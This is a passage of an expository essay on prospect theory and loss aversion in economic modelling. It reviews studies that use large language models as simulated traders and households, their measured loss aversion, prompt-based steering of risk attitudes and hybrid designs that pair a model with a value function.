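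Modellers therefore have no test for deciding which refusals to leave out of a welfare calculation. They can at least report a policy's effect in money as well as in scores. The dispute affects the conclusion only if the two have different signs, as they do for Samuelson's bet. Readers should then know that the conclusion depends on an unsettled question in psychology.

### Models that work "as if"

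Some economists would say that none of this matters for prediction. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. In his example, an expert billiards player shoots as if he knew the equations of motion, so the equations can predict his shots even if he has never seen them. On this view, the fact that people don't raise amounts of money to the power of 0.88 in their heads is no objection to the value function.

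In 2010 Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer accused behavioural economists of relying on the same defence as neoclassical economists, that people behave as if they followed the model's formulas. Behavioural economists had criticised expected utility for assuming calculations that people can't do, then proposed formulas that require even more calculation. Berg and Gigerenzer also objected that the extra parameters make it easy to fit data already collected, and wanted researchers to study how people actually decide.

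Their complaint about fitting is fair, since the value function is much less accurate when its parameters come from other studies. Their demand for realistic steps has less support, because Gigerenzer's own priority heuristic uses steps a person could easily carry out, yet it predicted choices far worse than prospect theory.

Experiments on attention suggest that prospect theory's parameters can describe something real about how people choose, even if nobody does the theory's calculations. In 2018 Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Murphy and Hertwig recorded which outcomes and probabilities people looked at before they chose. People who spent relatively more attention on losses than on gains had a higher $\lambda$, and those who paid less attention to probabilities had more strongly curved decision weights. In a second experiment the researchers steered people's attention towards losses or gains,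 and the estimates of $\lambda$ changed accordingly, so the link between attention and $\lambda$ can't be explained only by loss-averse people looking at losses because they fear them.

This limits Friedman's defence, because $\lambda$ may change when a bank redesigns its statements or the news is full of a market crash, whereas the billiards player's equations are the same in every hall. A modeller who wants to simulate a warning label or a new way of displaying losses can't hold $\lambda$ fixed, because the policy may work by changing it. A fixed $\lambda$ is a more reasonable approximation for a policy that changes only prices.

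### Experiments that could settle it

An experiment on people who already own a risky asset would separate loss aversion from inertia. The researcher would give some people a bet with equal chances of winning 120 and losing 100, let them hand it back, and offer the same bet to others. If losses weigh twice as much as gains and both groups measure gains and losses from their wealth without the bet, both should end up without it. If inertia is the cause, the first group will keep the bet and the second will refuse it. Owners may also keep the bet because they have come to count it as part of their wealth, so the researcher would need to ask them soon after giving it to them.

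To test the effect of context, researchers should have the same people answer one fixed set of bets twice, some weeks apart, once among bets with larger gains and once among bets with larger losses. The fixed set should cover a wide range of stakes, so that researchers can estimate curvature, loss aversion and general willingness to gamble separately from the same answers. If context changes only the general willingness to gamble, a modeller can keep $\lambda$ and add a term for context. If it changes the weight of losses, the agents need a memory of past gains and losses instead of a fixed value function.

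To show that loss aversion is an error, researchers need a riskless copy of a mixed bet and evidence that people understand the copy. Bernheim and colleagues put two options on the screen, state prominently that one task has no risk, and check what each person thinks the options pay. Their design would work if it included losses. For example, the copy of an even chance of winning 16 dollars or losing 10 dollars would pay 3 dollars for certain. Someone who refuses the bet but takes the copy dislikes the risk of losing. Someone who understands the copy and still refuses it has made a mistake, and if the same people also refuse the bet, their refusal of the bet is a poor guide to what they want.

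Even a clear result from such an experiment would not show whether $\lambda$ applies outside the laboratory. To find out, researchers would have to measure it in one activity and use it to predict the same people's behaviour in another, months later and with larger sums. Pension savers would suit this well, because they have large sums at stake, their records are accurate, and many of them see their gains and losses on a fixed date each year.

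## Letting a language model decide instead of a formula

An agent with a value function needs a reference point, an evaluation period and a $\lambda$ before it can choose, and evidence on real people suggests that all three depend on the situation. Some modellers now avoid setting them by having their program describe the agent's situation in words, send the description to a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given), and carry out the answer.

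Hashimoto and colleagues, for example, send a language model a trader's cash and shares, its unrealised profit or loss, the current price, the highest and lowest prices so far and a list of its past trades, and ask for an order. The code contains no value function, so any tendency to avoid losses has to come from the human writing in the model's training data, the wording of the prompt, or parameters that the modeller adds.

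### A few language-model traders among a thousand

Hashimoto and colleagues simulate a market of 1,000 traders over 500 days. Each day has 1,610 steps, and at each step one randomly chosen trader places an order. Ordinary traders forecast the price from the share's underlying value, the recent trend and random noise, then apply a conventional utility function. The researchers replaced between one and five of them with traders that use Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, to decide whether to buy or sell. Fixed rules still set the price and size of these orders, because language models are unreliable with numbers. The new traders place larger orders than the others, so a few of them can move the market, which keeps computing time low.

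The aim was to reproduce a pattern in real share prices, which tend to do worse after coming close to their all-time high. The table shows the change in return over the next ten days, in percentage points, when the price is ten percentage points closer to that high. The real figures come from 18 Japanese shares between 2015 and 2021.

| Market | Change in return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
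| Real shares | −0.73 | About 0.5 between shares |
| No language-model traders | −0.01 | 0.76 between runs |
| One | −0.67 | 0.78 |
| Two | −0.42 | 0.51 |
| Three | −0.32 | 0.52 |
| Four | −1.20 | 1.15 |
| Five | −1.31 | 1.90 |

Without language-model traders, the market did not show the pattern, though it did reproduce the other features the researchers checked, such as frequent extreme returns and higher trading volume in volatile periods. The effect of adding language-model traders is less certain than the averages suggest. All five estimates are negative, but each is based on five runs, and none individually differs reliably from zero. The researchers also did not compare these traders with the obvious alternative, a few large traders that use a value function with the past peak as its reference point.

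The language-model traders reacted to record prices. In one run they bought 2,023 times and sold 2,049 times overall, but at new price highs they bought 102 times and sold 291 times. Loss aversion could explain this, but so could the prompt, which tells traders to keep a balanced portfolio and to sell if they hold a lot of shares. The shares a trader holds are worth most when the price is at a record, so these instructions may lead it to sell then.

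A separate test makes the second explanation less likely. Each model owned 10 shares bought at 300 and had 30,000 in cash, so it did not need to sell to balance its holdings. Hashimoto and colleagues asked for a single order, 100 times in each situation. GPT-4o sold 97 times when the price had risen and bought 90 times when it had fallen. When the price was above 300 but below an earlier peak, GPT-4o bought 15 times instead of 3. Llama 3.1 8B also bought more, while Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed. The reference point therefore seems to shift a little towards past extremes in some models, but the purchase price matters far more, as it did for the students in Mannheim.

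Even this test can't distinguish the value function from a belief that prices return to their usual level, since someone who believed this would also sell after a rise and buy after a fall. The prompt asked for a non-zero order, so the model could not respond to a loss by holding the share and waiting, which is the behavior prospect theory implies.

### Whether the models dislike losses

Choices between gambles are a cleaner test, because the odds are stated and expectations about prices don't matter. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50/50 gamble, with stakes from 20 pence to 12 pounds. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two released in 2026, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. Estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and most were close to 1. Five of the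 models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% when it paid less. A simulated investor built on one of these five would behave much like an expected-value maximiser.

The models also rated how a gain or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of 6 to 12 pounds at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway down. The ratings flattened very quickly as amounts grew, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. But when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in a single prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is nearly a straight line. So asking about outcomes one at a time can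 produce a quite different value function from listing them together.

Other studies also find that loss aversion is weak or unstable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a $\lambda$ of about 1 for versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), larger models fitted the theory better than smaller ones, but $\lambda$ was above 1 for some models and below 1 for others, and some did not fit the theory at all. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) got the best fit by adding terms for a tendency to gamble or avoid gambling regardless of the amounts. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning models with conversational ones and also finds that choices between losses determine only the product of $\lambda$ and choice sensitivity.

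A language model with $\lambda$ near 1 would not reproduce the range of risk attitudes in the American public, even though most people in the survey by Chapman and co-workers were not loss averse. In that survey, 60% of adults accepted a bet that loses money on average. A model that follows average payoffs would refuse it every time, so a population of its copies would include no one who takes the bet.

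Whether a language model shows prospect theory's fourfold pattern of risk attitudes depends on the model and on how the prompt describes the participant. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave Oprea's task of valuing lotteries and riskless copies of them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Some prompts described the participant as very bad at maths, average, or a mathematical genius. Across 15,200 valuations, the results were generally the same for the lotteries and the copies, and the pattern never appeared in the lotteries alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku showed it strongly. The other three mostly answered with the average payoff, and showed the pattern most clearly when the prompt called them very bad at maths.

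Horton and colleagues think this tentatively supports Oprea's view that the fourfold pattern comes from complexity. They doubt that the models had memorised the result, because they found no well-established link in the literature between mathematical ability and the pattern. However, people who are bad at maths are also more likely to misread the instructions, which is the explanation Oprea's critics favour. Horton and colleagues accept that only human data can settle the dispute.

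Simulated trading gives mixed results. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds a robust disposition effect, even after controlling for the agents' price expectations. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran year-long market simulations to test, among other things, whether loss aversion keeps agents in the same trading style after losses, and found only partial agreement with behavioural theories. A third study found no human-like disposition effect. The markets, prompts and models all differed, so a modeller has to test the combination in use.

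### Asking for loss aversion in the prompt

In the third study, *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) used the prompt to set the parameters. They described the same agent either as a rational investor or as one who finds losses particularly painful, then offered it coin tosses that risked 100 dollars. The table gives the resulting $\lambda$.

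| Model | Rational investor | Loss-averse investor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 2.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.12 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.46 | 2.10 |

Yee and Koh conclude that models are too rational by default and that a suitable description corrects this. They say their human benchmark for loss aversion, 2.25, came from a sample of 300 people, but the 1992 estimate came from 25 students. Gemini 2.5 Pro is already close to the later human average of 1.955 when the prompt asks it to be rational.

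The description moves $\lambda$ in the right direction but not to a chosen value. A modeller who wants an average of 1.955 from GPT-4o could give the loss-averse description to 46% of the agents and the rational one to the rest, but that would produce two kinds of agent, whereas real people's values are spread over a wide range. The description also did not carry over properly to trading. Among real households, the share of gains sold divided by the share of losses sold is about 1.5. For the models it was 0.06 under the rational description and at most 0.21 under any other. A ratio of 1 means no disposition effect, so 0.06 would mean that the models sold losers far more readily than winners, although Yee and Koh call these results a near-zero disposition effect.

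They also simulated a market using one of their estimates, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue, not loss aversion. With the language model's value, returns over the first six months had a correlation of 0.18 with earlier returns. The correlation was 0.12 with an estimate from people and 0.14 in real American data.

Finer control through prompts is harder. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, wrote five descriptions running from high risk tolerance to high risk aversion and tested them in two existing market simulators with three types of investor. More cautious investors should place smaller orders, but in five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, the average order grew at least once as the description became more cautious. In one case it rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of wealth between the two most cautious descriptions.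 Each average rests on only ten decisions, so some reversals may be noise. Rewording also matters. In 44% of comparisons between descriptions with the same meaning, behaviour differed more than it normally does when a prompt is repeated.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, examined the model Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tied to a concept. A prompt asking for more risk aversion raised the activity of the matching feature but also changed many unrelated ones. Asking the model to be 1%, 2% or 3% more risk averse produced sudden jumps in its choices. When the request was strong enough, the model picked the less valuable of two equally risky projects, which no degree of risk aversion can justify.

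Directly increasing the risk-aversion feature changed the model's choices smoothly, and the model always picked the better project. A modeller could therefore use the feature to adjust risk aversion, but its setting is measured in units of internal activity rather than $\lambda$. The feature represents risk aversion in general, so anyone who wants loss aversion would have to find another feature and test it on mixed bets. This method also requires access to the model's internals, which a simulation that uses a closed commercial model doesn't have.

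### Personas that already contain the answer

In Dubedy's *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. It could stop at any time and play at most 50 rounds. The rich persona, with $10,000, played 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income persona 7.8, and the poor persona, with $50, 37.4. Dubedy concludes that the model reproduces prospect theory without being instructed to.

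That is hard to accept because the prompts told the rich persona to "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation". Prospect theory doesn't predict this by itself either. An agent with the 1992 parameters that measures gains and losses from its current balance turns down an even bet whether it owns 50 dollars or 10,000. For the theory to predict that the poor persona gambles, its reference point must be above 50 dollars, and the instruction to improve its finances nearly supplies one. Dubedy acknowledges that the model may just be completing a stereotype of rich and poor people. Giving all three personas the same goal would be a fairer test of the effect of wealth alone.

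The study's results are also a warning for simulations in which agents learn the odds by experience. The poor persona's assessment of the risk hardly changed over 50 rounds, and GPT-4.1 rated the machines as almost equally fair. On a scale of 0 to 100, it gave 60 to a machine that paid out half the time and 54 to one that paid out 35% of the time.

### Reciting the textbook

Language models are trained on many texts about prospect theory, so an agent may reproduce what those texts say instead of simulating a person. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B the abstract of one of three reviews, which put the average loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07, and then asked the models whether they would accept coin-toss gambles. The models' choices were more loss averse when the review reported a higher $\lambda$, even though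 the texts treated loss aversion as a bias.

The prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, so following that instruction explains part of the copying. But modellers often do something similar when they mention loss aversion in an agent's description. This is circular because the modeller takes a number from the literature, puts it into the prompt and gets it back as behaviour.

There are ways to check whether a model is only matching a familiar pattern. For a different experiment, on whether price rises are fair, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages, wrote ten versions with other goods and places, and asked GPT-4 for ten more designed to change the answer. Yee and Koh wrote scenarios in which the textbook bias would be a plain mistake. The models avoided the mistake in 79% to 88% of the scenarios on loss aversion, but in only 5% to 15% of those on representativeness,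 the tendency to judge a company by how good its story sounds. For representativeness, then, they were mostly matching a pattern.

### Carrying the parameters beside the text

Chen and colleagues simulate households that decide whether to work and how much to spend. They store each household's reference point, $\lambda$ and probability-weighting parameter outside the text, and simple rules update these every period. For example, the reference point moves a tenth of the way towards current wealth, and $\lambda$ changes by a small random amount. A Qwen3 model receives the three numbers, the household's accounts and a short written history, and makes the decision.

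Chen and colleagues wanted to keep agents from becoming alike in long simulations. To save computing, programs usually compress each agent's history into a summary, and after many rounds of this the agents lose their differences. The researchers measured diversity as the effective number of distinct agents divided by the actual number. With 500 households, diversity was 57% in their system, compared with 20% in one that relied on summaries and 31% in one where agents wrote periodic reflections. Their system's score for how realistic the economy's fluctuations were rose from 82.9% with 100 households to 85.3% with 500, while a strong earlier system's score rose only from 81.8% to 82.0%.

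The diversity figures overstate the method's benefit. Half of the measure compares households' recent behaviour, but the other half compares the three stored numbers, which the program keeps different across households. If the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.02 per period, they alone would spread $\lambda$ by about 0.28 after 200 periods, even if every household behaved the same way. This objection does not apply to the gain in realism, but that gain is small. The program also never calculates a value-function score. The effect of a $\lambda$ of 2.25 on a household's spending depends on how the language model interprets the number, so this design has the same uncertainty as prompting. Replacing $\lambda$ with a meaningless number of the same size would show how much the theory contributes.

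### Repeatability, cost and context

A formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but language models usually include some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Yee and Koh found their estimates stable up to a temperature of 0.7 but much noisier at 1.0, the setting that both Dubedy and Horton and colleagues used. Repeated runs can average out this noise, but they don't help when the model itself changes or disappears. Marks and Vollberg used a service that may change which version a model name refers to over time, and the provider withdrew one of their models before the main experiment. Downloading a model with open weights avoids this problem but limits the choice to models available in that form.

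Horton and colleagues ran an experiment with a few thousand questions in minutes for a trivial sum, but the cost grows quickly when every agent consults a model every day. Cao and colleagues used about 37 million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure use, to simulate 500 small investors for six trading days. That is roughly 12,300 tokens per investor per day. At that rate, simulating 10,000 investors for a year of 250 trading days would take about 31 billion tokens. The 800 runs needed to test every combination of the value function's parts would take 25 trillion, whereas an ordinary computer could do the same work with a value function.

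Language models handle context better than a formula does. They can read a news report, a neighbour's complaint or the terms of an insurance policy, whereas a modeller has to turn these into outcomes and probabilities before applying $v(x)$. People's choices also depend on wording, so some sensitivity to wording is realistic in a simulated agent. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models in a range of scenarios and found that their appetite for risk depended on the description of the scenario as well as on whether the outcomes were gains or losses.

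A language model may respond to context differently from the people it represents. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini with survey answers from four datasets. The models' choices were further from the real answers when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' own language.

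### Combining a model with a formula

A simulation can combine a language model with a formula. In the market that Cao and colleagues built, a language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the news once for each of three types of investor and returns scores for factors such as valuation and sentiment. Each simulated investor adds some random variation to the scores, then applies an explicit utility rule with its own risk parameter, cash and shares. Increasing the number of investors from 50 to 1,000 required no extra calls to read the news, and changing the risk parameter had a consistent effect on orders.

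With the formula, simulated returns had a correlation of 0.26 with real returns for 50 Chinese shares over 117 trading days in 2025. Two simulators in which a language model makes every decision reached 0.25 and 0.20, while a purely rule-based market reached −0.09. Most of the improvement over the rule-based market seems to come from reading the news. The formula adds control and saves money without making the simulated prices noticeably less realistic.

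A modeller could replace their utility rule with a prospect-theory value function. Suppose the language model, given the news, estimates a 60% chance that the share from the first example rises from 50 to 56 and a 40% chance that it falls to 45. With an exponent of 0.88 and unweighted probabilities, a trader who owns 10 shares sells if its $\lambda$ is above 1.76 and buys if it is lower. Two traders given the same story can then act differently because the modeller has set different values of $\lambda$ for them.

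If the language model has to make the final decision, the modeller can still adjust it to match human data more closely. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) gave 1,000 agents the measured traits of 1,000 real Americans, including risk aversion over gains, losses and mixed bets. The agents then played a game in which one player proposes how to divide 100 coins and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Without the traits, the models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins, whereas people become more willing to accept as offers rise.

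Listing all 21 traits in the prompt brought the responses closer to the human ones. It reduced the distance between the two distributions, by a standard measure, by 69% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with only six traits, which reduced the distance by 64%. Proposals improved much less, perhaps because a proposer also has to predict the other player. Kitadai and colleagues took the traits and the game results from different groups of people, so they could compare the two distributions but not each agent with the person whose traits it was given.

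The game involves no gambles, so it can't show whether an agent given a person's measured loss aversion will treat losses as that person does. Testing this would take a survey with two sets of mixed bets. The modeller would describe each respondent to the language model using their choices in the first set, then compare the model's choices in the second set with theirs. Fitting a value function to the first set and testing it on the second would show whether the language model predicts choices any better. Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices, could also be tested, provided that the survey wasn't in its training data.
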